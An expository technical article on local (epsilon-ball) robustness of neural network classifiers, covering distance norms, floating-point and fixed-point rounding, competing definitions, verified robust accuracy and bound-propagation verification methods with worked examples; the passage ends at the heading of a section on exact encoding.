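# Epsilon-ball robustness of neural classifiers: the property over real numbers and over floating-point and integer arithmetic

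## Classifiers, distances and computer numbers

A classifier is locally robust at a chosen input if it gives the same label to every input within a distance epsilon of that input. These inputs make up the epsilon-ball. Researchers in formal verification, which proves statements about programs, have built tools that try to prove or refute local robustness for a given neural network and input. Most of these tools assume that the network computes with real numbers and never rounds. The networks that people run use floating-point numbers or integers and round at almost every step, so a correct proof can describe a function slightly different from the one the machine computes. Understanding this difference requires some knowledge of what a neural classifier computes, how to measure the distance between two inputs, and how a computer stores and rounds numbers.

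### Classifiers and layers

A classifier is a function that takes a vector (a list of numbers) and returns one score per class. The label is the class with the largest score, and papers write this last step as ArgMax. A network for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, takes 784 numbers (28 by 28 pixels) and returns ten scores. Only the order of the scores affects the label, so 4.1 for "3" against 3.9 for "8" gives the same label as 41 against 3. However, a much smaller change in the scores would change the label in the first case.

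The scores come out of a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector z by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and passes every entry of the result through a simple function, the activation. The commonest activation is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers by zero:

a = Wz + b, output = ReLU(a), where ReLU(t) = max(0, t).

Suppose W has the rows (1, −2) and (3, 1), b is (0.5, 0) and the input is (0.2, 0.4). The first entry of a is 0.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.1, and the second is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1. ReLU changes the −0.1 to 0 and leaves the 1 unchanged. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, and the network only does this arithmetic. The last layer usually omits ReLU so that scores can be negative.

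A layer that maps the 784 pixels of a digit image to 100 outputs needs 784 multiplications and 784 additions for each output (783 to sum the products and one to add the bias). That is 156,800 operations, and on a computer nearly every one of them can introduce a rounding error. ReLU adds no rounding error, because it returns either zero or the number it received, but smooth activations such as the sigmoid do. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, restricts the analysis to activations that, like ReLU, add no rounding error.

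### Adversarial examples

Interest in nearby inputs goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, first circulated in December 2013. They took images that a trained network labelled correctly and used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise does far less damage. Digits under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them still got the right label about half the time, while much fainter distortions computed for the specific network caused errors every time. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that plain linear classifiers have the same weakness, so depth is not the cause.

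Researchers then proposed defences, most of which failed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed detection methods, Athalye and colleagues bypassed seven of the nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference, and Tramèr and colleagues then broke all thirteen they examined. A defence that has withstood every attack tried so far may still fail against a new one, which is the practical reason for wanting a proof.

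### Two ways to measure distance

Two measures of the distance between inputs are in common use. Both start from the entry-by-entry difference between the two inputs. The l-infinity norm of that difference is the largest absolute value among its entries. The l2 norm is its ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The inputs (0.50, 0.20) and (0.53, 0.16) differ by (0.03, −0.04), so their l-infinity distance is 0.04 and their l2 distance is 0.05. With epsilon at 0.045, the second input lies inside the l-infinity ball around the first but outside the l2 ball. For inputs of two numbers, the l-infinity ball is a square and the l2 ball is a disc.

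For images, epsilon is often written as a fraction with denominator 255, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255 and software divides by 255 to bring the values between 0 and 1. An l-infinity perturbation of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets every colour value move up or down by as much as 8 levels, independently of the others. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with making this the standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs. Each photograph has 3,072 values, and each value has up to 17 permitted settings. The ball can therefore contain 17³⁰⁷² different images, a number with 3,780 digits, which is far too many to check one at a time.

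Attacks search the ball instead. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyses leaderboard data with entries up to 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in that data labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly, and 75.28% when a standard battery of attacks may shift each value by up to 8/255. The second figure includes every image on which those attacks failed, so it is an upper bound on the share that no attack could flip.

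The other usual CIFAR-10 setting is an l2 distance of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times that limit. Changing a single value by 127 levels out of 255 stays within the l2 limit but exceeds the 8/255 limit. Neither ball contains the other, so a result for one norm does not carry over to the other at these sizes.

### Floating-point numbers

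A floating-point number is scientific notation in base two, with a sign, a significand (the digits) and an exponent (the power of two that scales them). For example, 6.5 is +1.101 × 2² in binary, where 1.101 stands for 1 + 1/2 + 1/8. The format fixes the range of the exponent and the number of binary digits in the significand, called the precision p. Float32, the usual format for neural networks, uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significand. Its precision is 24 because the leading digit of an ordinary, or normal, number is always 1 and needs no storage.

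A toy format shows nearly everything of interest. Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023), in *Floating-point arithmetic*, use one with three significant binary digits and exponents from −2 to 2. From 1 upwards, its numbers are

1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.

The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two, from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1. Floating-point formats used in practice behave the same way.

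The exact sum or product of two numbers on the grid is usually not on the grid itself. The IEEE 754 standard, first published in 1985 and last revised in 2019, requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to return the same value as computing the exact result and rounding it once. The default rule rounds to the nearest number on the grid. If the exact result is halfway between two neighbours, the rule picks the one whose last binary digit is 0, which is called "ties to even". In the toy format, 2.25 rounds to 2 and 2.75 rounds to 3. Always rounding halves upwards would be simpler, but it would bias long sums upwards. The standard also provides rounding upwards, downwards and towards zero, which programmers use when they need a guaranteed upper or lower bound on a result.

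The size of the error follows from the spacing. Since the gaps grow in step with the numbers, the error of one rounding is at most a fixed fraction of the exact result. That fraction is the unit roundoff, u, and it equals 2⁻ᵖ. In symbols, with fl for the computed result and ∘ for any of the four operations,

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u.

In the toy format u is 1/8. Adding 4 and 0.5 gives exactly 4.5, a tie, which rounds to 4; the error is one ninth of the exact result, just inside the bound. The addition has simply lost the 0.5. Adding another 0.5 to that 4 loses it again, whereas adding the two halves first and then the 4 gives 5, so the result of a sum depends on the order of its additions. (Some authors prefer the term machine epsilon. In *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (2020) that means 2u, while Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are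 Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, use it for u itself.)

The three formats that matter most here, with approximate values, are these:

| Format | Precision p | Unit roundoff u | Smallest positive number | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 |
| float32 | 24 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
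| float64 | 53 | 2⁻⁵³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

A relative error of six parts in a hundred million is harmless for one operation on numbers of ordinary size, but rounding can erase or nearly double a small perturbation when it is added to a large number. Around one million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart. Adding 4/255 to a million in float32 gives exactly a million, while adding 8/255, which is slightly more than half a gap, gives 1,000,000.0625. Rounding starts even before the first layer. Of the 256 possible pixel values k/255, only 0 and 1 have an exact binary form, and software rounds the other 254 when it loads the image.

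The bound on relative error fails at both ends of the range. Close to zero the exponent can go no lower, and the remaining numbers are evenly spaced subnormals, which have fewer significant digits. In the toy format these are 1/16, 1/8 and 3/16. Half of 3/16 is 3/32, a tie that rounds to 1/8, so the result is off by a third. The absolute error of a product in this region is still at most half the smallest positive number of the format, and sums in this region are exact. Some software replaces subnormals with zero, which Murray has to treat as a separate case.

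A result overflows when it is too large for the format. The largest number in the toy format is 7, and an exact result of 7.5 or more becomes infinity. An operation such as infinity minus infinity then produces a special value called NaN, "not a number". If any score is NaN, "the largest score" has no clear meaning. Overflow is rare in float32, but fairly ordinary networks can overflow in float16, whose largest number is 65,504.

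The designers of the standard meant float16 for storage only, but people compute with it anyway because smaller formats move through memory faster. Training networks is more sensitive to the range of exponents than to the number of digits, which led to another 16-bit format, bfloat16, with the exponent range of float32 but only 8 bits of precision. Ordinary processors mostly comply with the standard and graphics processors mostly can, but in 2023 Boldo and colleagues found that specialised machine-learning hardware was far from complying. Its makers often do not document the arithmetic clearly, which makes it very hard to prove anything about a program that runs on it.

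### Fixed-point numbers and integers

Fixed-point arithmetic uses the same exponent for every number. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) describes a fixed-point format by its total number of bits, b, and its number of fractional bits, f. The format's numbers are n/2ᶠ, where n is a signed b-bit integer. With b = 8 and f = 4, they run from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625, and with f = 0 they are integers. Sums are exact as long as they stay in range, but products need rounding. The rounding error is at most half a step, whatever the size of the result. With f = 4 that is 0.03125, which is small relative to 7 but large relative to 0.05. Overflow happens at much smaller values than in floating point, and the designer must choose whether results stay at the largest value or wrap round to the other end of the range,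 so that 8 becomes −8. Fixed-point arithmetic is common in embedded systems and special-purpose chips, and networks that store their weights and intermediate values this way are called quantised networks.

### One list of weights, several functions

The same weights and biases define more than one function. The real-number network carries out every operation exactly and accepts any real vector. An executed network carries out the operations in float32, float16 or 8-bit fixed point, so it accepts only vectors that the format can represent and rounds while computing its scores. The scores of the two usually agree to several digits, but where the best two scores are close, a difference in the last digit can change the label. A robustness proof covers every input in a ball, including those where the best two scores are closest, so it must specify which number system it applies to.

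## The property: the same label throughout an epsilon-ball

Write F(x) for the label that a classifier gives to an input x. For a chosen norm and a chosen ε, the classifier is locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: F(x′) = F(x).

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses this form for any norm, and Murray uses it for l2. Here F is the real-number network, so x′ ranges over all real vectors in the ball, including those that a number format cannot represent.

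The property is difficult to prove mostly because it must hold for every x′ in the ball. A single x′ with a different label refutes it, so finding the same label at a million x′ does not prove it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property covers vectors that belong to no data set.

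Verifiers often work on the negation of this property. At VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, each robustness problem describes a counterexample, which is an input inside the box around the centre that the network gives a different label. A tool proves robustness by showing that no such input exists, and refutes it by producing one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct answer of either kind earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

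### Margins, and a network to solve by hand

Labels are awkward to reason about because they jump from one value to another, whereas scores change continuously. Let c be the label at the centre and f_j(x′) the score of class j at x′. The margin over a competing class j is

m_j(x′) = f_c(x′) − f_j(x′).

The classifier is locally robust at x if m_j(x′) > 0 for every competing class j and every x′ in the ball. A verifier can prove this by finding the smallest value of each margin over the ball and checking that it is positive. A ten-class network gives nine minimisation problems.

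Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

score of A = h₁ + 1, score of B = h₂.

At the centre (1, 0) both hidden units equal 1, so the scores are 2 and 1, the label is A and the margin is 1. Close to the centre x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both positive, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The margin there is

(x₁ + x₂ + 1) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂ + 1.

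The first input cancels out, so only lowering x₂ reduces the margin, which reaches zero at x₂ = −0.5. The closest point to the centre with that value is (1, −0.5), at distance 0.5 in both the l-infinity and the l2 norm. The formula holds within that distance because x₁ stays between 0.5 and 1.5 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, so neither sum goes negative. With ε = 0.4, the smallest margin in the ball is 0.2, so the network is locally robust. With ε = 0.6, it is not, because (1, −0.6) has scores 1.4 and 1.6 and so gets label B.

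The number 0.5 is the robustness radius of the centre, its distance from the decision boundary. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call the distance to the nearest misclassified input the minimum adversarial distortion. The radius is defined as the greatest lower bound of the distances to inputs with another label, because there may be no nearest one. In the example, every nearby point with label B has x₂ below −0.5, so its distance from the centre is greater than 0.5 but can be arbitrarily close to it.

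A certified radius is any ε at which a certifier has proved robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. For the centre (1, 0), a certified radius of 0.3 is correct but loose, and 0.55 would be a false certificate. Since robustness at one ε implies robustness at every smaller one, a complete verifier can approximate the true radius by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

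### Tied scores and the edge of the ball

What happens at exactly ε = 0.5? In the closed l-infinity ball around (1, 0), the two scores are equal along the whole bottom edge, from (0.5, −0.5) to (1.5, −0.5). The closed l2 ball touches the tie at the single point (1, −0.5). Whether the network is robust at 0.5 then depends on what a tie means, and published definitions differ:

- Tjeng and colleagues count a violation only when another score is strictly higher, so a tie passes.
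- Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, ask only for margins of at least 0, so a tie passes here too. Their list of margins includes the class's difference with itself, which is always 0, so a strict test could never succeed.
- *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) requires every other score to be strictly lower, so a tie fails.

Definitions that use ArgMax need a rule for ties, which is usually to take the first class in the list. The example network is robust at 0.5 if A is listed first but not if B is listed first, even though the scores are the same.

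Under the strict form, a network that is robust on a closed ball of radius ε is also robust at a slightly larger ε. A continuous function reaches its minimum on a closed, bounded ball, so if a margin is positive at every point, its minimum is positive too. An open ball, which leaves out its edge, doesn't guarantee this. At ε = 0.5, every margin inside the open ball is positive, but the values come arbitrarily close to zero.

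Exact ties are rare among real-number scores, but they have caused certification errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes one in the certifier that Leino and colleagues released. That certifier compares the top score with the highest value that any competitor could reach within the ball. The code should have excluded only the predicted class from the competitors, but it excluded every class whose score equalled the top one. When all scores were equal, no competitors remained, and the program certified the input at every ε, although its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for models trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

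Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the stated input limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove the property while another reported a counterexample just outside the ball, and the rules could count both results as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the original limits exactly.

### Valid inputs and the label at the centre

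Some points in the ball may not be valid inputs. Tjeng and colleagues intersect the ball with the set of valid inputs, which for images means pixel values between 0 and 1. A black background pixel in a digit image then ranges over [0, 0.1] at ε = 0.1, instead of [−0.1, 0.1]. Szász and colleagues allow every real vector as an input.

This choice can change whether the network counts as robust. If x₁ and x₂ in the example are pixel values, the centre (1, 0) is a corner of the valid square, and x₂ cannot fall below 0. The margin is at least 1 everywhere in that square, so the network is robust at (1, 0) for every ε when the ball is clipped. A proof for the whole ball also covers the clipped ball, but a counterexample outside the valid square, such as (1, −0.6), refutes only the unclipped property.

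Definitions also differ in which label the rest of the ball has to match. Leino and colleagues, Murray, and Szász and colleagues use the label that the network gives to the centre. Tjeng and colleagues use the true label, so a misclassified input fails even at ε = 0. The two versions are equivalent for a correctly classified input. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) prefer the network's own label in most cases, because a training objective built on the true label mixes accuracy with robustness and penalises a network that is stable but wrong.

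The network's own label also keeps the meaning of a certificate clear: the label is stable, and it may be stably wrong.

### Verified robust accuracy

For a whole test set, the usual summary is verified robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network labels correctly and for which a certifier proves local robustness at ε. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network labels correctly and whose label a given set of attacks fails to change. The true robust accuracy lies between them:

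verified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

A certifier can fail to prove robustness that holds, and an attack can miss a counterexample that exists, so *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) treats verification as tightening an interval around the true robust accuracy. The interval sometimes shrinks to a single value, as it did for one MNIST classifier at an l-infinity ε of 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues found a counterexample for 4.38% of test images and certified the rest, which puts the robust accuracy of the real-number network at 95.62%.

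The results of Tobler and colleagues separate the two conditions inside verified robust accuracy. All values of ε are l2 distances:

| Data set | ε | Correct | Certified | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% |

On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of all test images received a certificate for a wrong label. The network is stable around those images and the certificates are sound, but a user who looked only at the certificate would be misled.

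Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) prove in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that if an adversary may move each input drawn from a distribution by up to ε in any way, the classifier's accuracy on the altered inputs is never lower than its verified robust accuracy on the original distribution. A finite test set only estimates that verified robust accuracy, but with 10,000 independent test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% probability.

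The theorem assumes that moving an input by up to ε never changes its true label. Mangal and colleagues call this assumption mild, which is usually right for small ε, but it fails at some of the values used in published experiments.

### Related properties

Several other properties are also called robustness. Casadio and colleagues compare four of them, each of which must hold for every x′ in the ball around x. Here f is the vector of scores, converted to probabilities where a definition uses them.

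| Name | Condition on every x′ in the ball |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | The true class has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | The true class has a probability above η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ |

Classification robustness is local robustness where the label at the centre is the true one. Strong classification robustness implies it when η is above 0.5, since only one class can have more than half the probability. With a lower η, another class could have a higher probability. Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL. The converse fails because standard robustness allows a jump of size δ arbitrarily close to the centre, which Lipschitz robustness rules out for any fixed L.

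Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with an ambiguous handwritten digit that a network classifies as a 7 with probability 51%. If a small perturbation lowers this to 49%, the label changes to 9, so classification robustness fails even though the output has barely changed and standard robustness holds. If the perturbation instead raises the probability to 91%, the label stays the same and classification robustness holds, but the output has changed too much for standard robustness. For a clear digit that starts at 85%, a fall to 83% satisfies both definitions, and a fall to 45% violates both.

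Their experiments show that a network can satisfy standard robustness on nearly all images but classification robustness on far fewer. They trained small networks on Fashion MNIST and on German traffic signs, limited the scores to between −100 and 100, and ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images per data set, with an l-infinity ε of 0.1 and a limit δ of 10 on the change in the scores. After training for Lipschitz robustness, the Fashion MNIST network satisfied standard robustness on 100% of the images and classification robustness on 34%. For the traffic signs, the figures were 97% and 4.5%. The top two classes can easily change places even when the change in the scores stays within this limit.

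Random sampling would have missed most of the failures. Random points from the balls satisfied standard robustness 100% of the time and strong classification robustness more than 98% of the time, rates that Casadio and colleagues call deceptively high.

They recommend avoiding both classification properties where possible, because the requirement becomes inconsistent when a ball crosses a true class boundary. They acknowledge that classification robustness is the easiest of the four to interpret, since its only parameter is ε. Standard robustness also needs a δ, whose value must be justified. Local robustness is the relevant property for a system that acts only on the label.

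Lipschitz robustness is a condition on the scores. The label cannot satisfy it, as Brau and colleagues note, because the label jumps at every decision boundary and a Lipschitz function has no jumps. Slowly changing scores help keep the label stable, but only together with a margin. The example network's scores change at the same rate at (1, 0) and (1, −0.4), but the robustness radius is 0.5 at (1, 0) and 0.1 at (1, −0.4), where the margin is only 0.2.

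### Global robustness and the option to abstain

Local robustness concerns one centre at a time. A classifier that uses more than one label cannot be robust at every centre, because inputs close enough to its decision boundary have a differently labelled neighbour within ε. Leino and colleagues address this by adding an output, ⊥, with which the classifier abstains. They call a classifier globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, both get the same label or at least one gets ⊥. Such a classifier abstains on a strip at least ε wide between any two classes.

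Their construction needs a number K_i for each class, an upper bound on how fast the score of class i can change per unit of distance. If the scores at x are y₁, y₂ and so on, and class j has the highest, the score of ⊥ is

y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_j)ε over all i ≠ j.

The rule adds to each competitor's score the most that score could rise within the ball and the most the leading score y_j could fall. If y_j is higher than all of these sums, no competitor can overtake it anywhere in the ball, and the classifier returns label j. Otherwise it abstains. For the example network, the rule certifies the input (1, 0) up to an l2 distance of about 0.35, while the true radius is 0.5.

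Applying this rule at ε/2 is enough to make a classifier globally robust at ε. If two inputs at most ε apart received different labels, their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both and would need both labels, which is impossible. By the same reasoning, if a classifier is locally robust at ε around two inputs and labels them differently, the inputs are more than 2ε apart.

A classifier that always abstains is globally robust but useless, so the definition is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy. Attackers can also exploit abstention. Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, attacked certified classifiers by forcing them to reject inputs that they could otherwise have classified correctly. Local robustness at 2ε around an input would prevent this, because every point within ε of that input would then be locally robust at ε.

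*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classifies global robustness as a relational property, one that compares several runs of the network, whereas local robustness fixes the centre and concerns the outputs a single run can reach.

### Where the property and the task disagree

A classifier that gives every input the same label is locally robust at every input, for every ε and in every norm, so its robustness radius is infinite. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its verified robust accuracy is only 10%. Robustness figures therefore mean little without accuracy.

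Even with an accurate classifier, an input that an attacker has already altered can receive a certificate. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, stresses that certificates therefore do not distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. Mangal and colleagues say that certifying each input as it arrives does protect against an attacker. Both are right, because they make different assumptions about how far the attacker can move an input. Distance is symmetric, so if the attacker moves an input by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the altered input. If the altered input is certified at ε, the original has the same label, and the attack changed nothing. An attacker who can move the input further than ε may push it far enough into the wrong region that it receives a sound certificate for the wrong label.

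A classifier can fail the property without being defective. A good classifier should change its answer close to the digit that looks 51% like a 7, because people see a boundary there too. In the example network, the point (1, −0.4) may have the correct label and still fail at ε = 0.2. By the midpoint argument, no classifier can be both correct and locally robust at two training images that have different true labels and lie within 2ε of each other.

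Large values of ε cause the opposite problem, because the ball then contains inputs whose true label differs from that of the centre. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST at an l-infinity distance of 0.4. They used an algorithm to push each of 100 test digits towards a digit of another class without leaving the ball. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor, under the same limit. Forty people labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

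Tramèr and colleagues ran these images through a model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at that distance. On the 100 automatic examples, the model kept the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof, but matched the human labels on only 63%. On the 50 handmade examples, it matched them on 12%. They accept the proof as mathematically correct. The model was robust to changes that should have altered its label, and on those images the assumption behind Mangal and colleagues' theorem does not hold.

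ε cannot go much higher. At an l-infinity distance of 0.5, the ball around every image contains the grey image with all pixels at 0.5, so no classifier can be robust at two images with different labels.

Smaller perturbations of photographs can cause the same problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust model got wrong, and judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had either made the labelled object unrecognisable or added something that belonged to another class. A classifier would have to give some wrong answers to get a perfect score on such a test.

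### Are norm balls worth certifying?

Critics object that a norm ball poorly models how inputs change in practice. Mangal and colleagues describe two parts to this objection. First, the ball is too weak a threat model, because real attackers do not limit themselves to it. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed eyeglasses and road-sign recognition with patches. Harmless changes can also fall outside the ball. Shifting a white-on-black digit one pixel sideways does not change how it reads, but pixels along the edge of the stroke go from about 0 to about 1, so the l-infinity distance is close to its maximum. Second, the ball is too strong a threat model, because it lets the attacker set every pixel independently, and few attackers have that much control.

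Mangal and colleagues defend norm balls as a minimal requirement. Nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person" that a verifier could use. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks, which would make any proof that relied on the second network worthless. Tramèr and colleagues, who criticize norm balls, prove a result that supports this part of the defence. If some distance always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, giving each new input the label of its nearest labelled example would solve the classification task perfectly. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as the task itself.

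Mangal and colleagues also point out that methods for norm balls work for other changes to the input. A verifier can describe a rotation by its angle and put the ball around the angle instead of the pixels. The guarantee then covers every rotation up to, say, 10 degrees, but nothing outside the specified family of changes.

The complaint that the ball is too strong a requirement matters less for a certificate. A proof that covers more perturbations than an attacker can produce also covers the ones the attacker can produce. However, some inputs fail the test even though no realistic attacker could exploit them.

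The defence is most convincing when ε is small. If a classifier changes its label when every pixel of an unambiguous image moves by 1/255, it has a fault however we interpret images, and local robustness expresses that fault precisely enough for a proof. At an l-infinity distance of 0.4 on MNIST, a classifier can satisfy the same formula only by giving some wrong answers. The definition does not distinguish these situations, so whoever chooses ε has to justify it from knowledge of the task.

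## How the property is proved over the real numbers

A verifier proves local robustness by finding a positive lower bound on every margin throughout the ball. The main methods differ in how close their bounds are to the true smallest margin and in how long they take.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can answer that an input is robust, that it is not, or that the outcome is unknown. Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if every input it reports as robust is robust, and complete if it reports every robust input as robust. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that runs an attack and answers "robust" whenever the attack fails is complete, because a robust input has no counterexample to find, but it is unsound, because the attack can miss a counterexample when there is one.

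SobolBox, a tool entered in VNN-COMP, works much like that second program. It samples the ball, refines the most promising points with an optimiser, and reports robustness if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these reports as high-confidence but unsound. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) count 55 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with 5 for the next tool.

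Soundness always refers to a particular network, which in this section is the real-number network. When a sound but incomplete verifier returns "unknown", the network may or may not be robust at that input. A complete verifier would settle every case given unlimited time, but in practice it also returns "unknown" when it times out.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, replaces each input and each value the network computes with an interval that is certain to contain it. To find the lower end of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. It swaps these choices to find the upper end, then applies ReLU to both ends. The whole process takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

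In the example network, the l-infinity ball around (1, 0) lets x₁ range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and x₂ from −ε to ε. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ then lie between 1 − 2ε and 1 + 2ε. For ε up to 0.5 these intervals contain no negative numbers, so ReLU changes nothing. The score of A is at least 2 − 2ε and the score of B at most 1 + 2ε, which gives

margin ≥ (2 − 2ε) − (1 + 2ε) = 1 − 4ε.

The bound is positive only for ε below 0.25, half the true radius. At ε = 0.4 it is −0.6, while the smallest margin in the ball is 0.2. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest score of A, at x₁ = 1 − ε, with the highest score of B, at x₁ = 1 + ε, and no single input gives both. Interval arithmetic allows this combination because it keeps the range of each score but not the inputs that produce the ends of that range.

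This loss can grow from layer to layer, so intervals often prove nothing about an ordinary deep network. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) trained networks with an objective based on the interval bounds, which made the bounds tight. The results beat those of more elaborate methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs.

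### Keeping the linear terms

A more precise method stores a formula for each value instead of a range. Close to (1, 0), the hidden units are exactly x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Subtracting the formulas for the two scores gives the margin found earlier, 2x₂ + 1. The smallest value of a linear function over a ball has a simple form. For a function c·x + d and a centre x₀, it is

c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖₁ for the l-infinity ball, and c·x₀ + d − ε‖c‖₂ for the l2 ball,

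where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. With c = (0, 2) and d = 1, both expressions equal 1 − 2ε. This proves robustness for every ε below 0.5, which is all there is to prove.

The calculation was exact because neither hidden unit changed sign inside the ball. If the input a to a ReLU can be anywhere from l < 0 to u > 0, no single line describes the output, and the verifier encloses it between two lines instead. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

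ReLU(a) ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

Any line αa with slope α between 0 and 1 works as the lower line. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) presented this approach as CROWN and extended it to sigmoid, tanh and arctan, with lines that adapt to each unit's range. The verifier starts from the margin and substitutes these lines layer by layer, back to the input. It uses the upper or lower line depending on the sign of the coefficient.

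Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, use a similar scheme in their tool DeepPoly. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per unit, because keeping both 0 and a as lower bounds could multiply the number of constraints at every layer. It chooses whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines, so it uses a when u is larger than −l and 0 otherwise.

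In their worked example, the formulas show which score is larger when the ranges alone cannot. The first layer is the same as in the example network, both inputs range over [−1, 1], and the two final scores lie in the overlapping ranges [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. The first score is x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 and the second is x₁₀, where x₉ and x₁₀ are outputs of the last hidden layer. The first score therefore exceeds the second by x₉ + 1, which is at least 1 because a ReLU output is never negative.

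Enclosing a ReLU between lines can still lose too much. Take the example network at the centre (0.3, 0) with an l-infinity ε of 0.45. The smallest margin in this ball is 0.1, so the network is robust there. The inputs to both ReLUs now range from −0.6 to 1.2, and the upper line for the second unit is (2/3)(x₁ − x₂) + 0.4. With DeepPoly's choice of x₁ + x₂ as the lower line for the first unit,

margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + 1 − (2/3)(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4 = x₁/3 + 5x₂/3 + 0.6.

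The smallest value of this expression over the ball is −0.2, so the attempt fails. Changing the lower line's slope to 2/3 raises the bound to 0, the highest any slope can give, but the proof needs a positive bound. The tool α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. This search helps in many cases, but it cannot produce a positive bound in a case like this one.

### Exact encoding, and branch and bound

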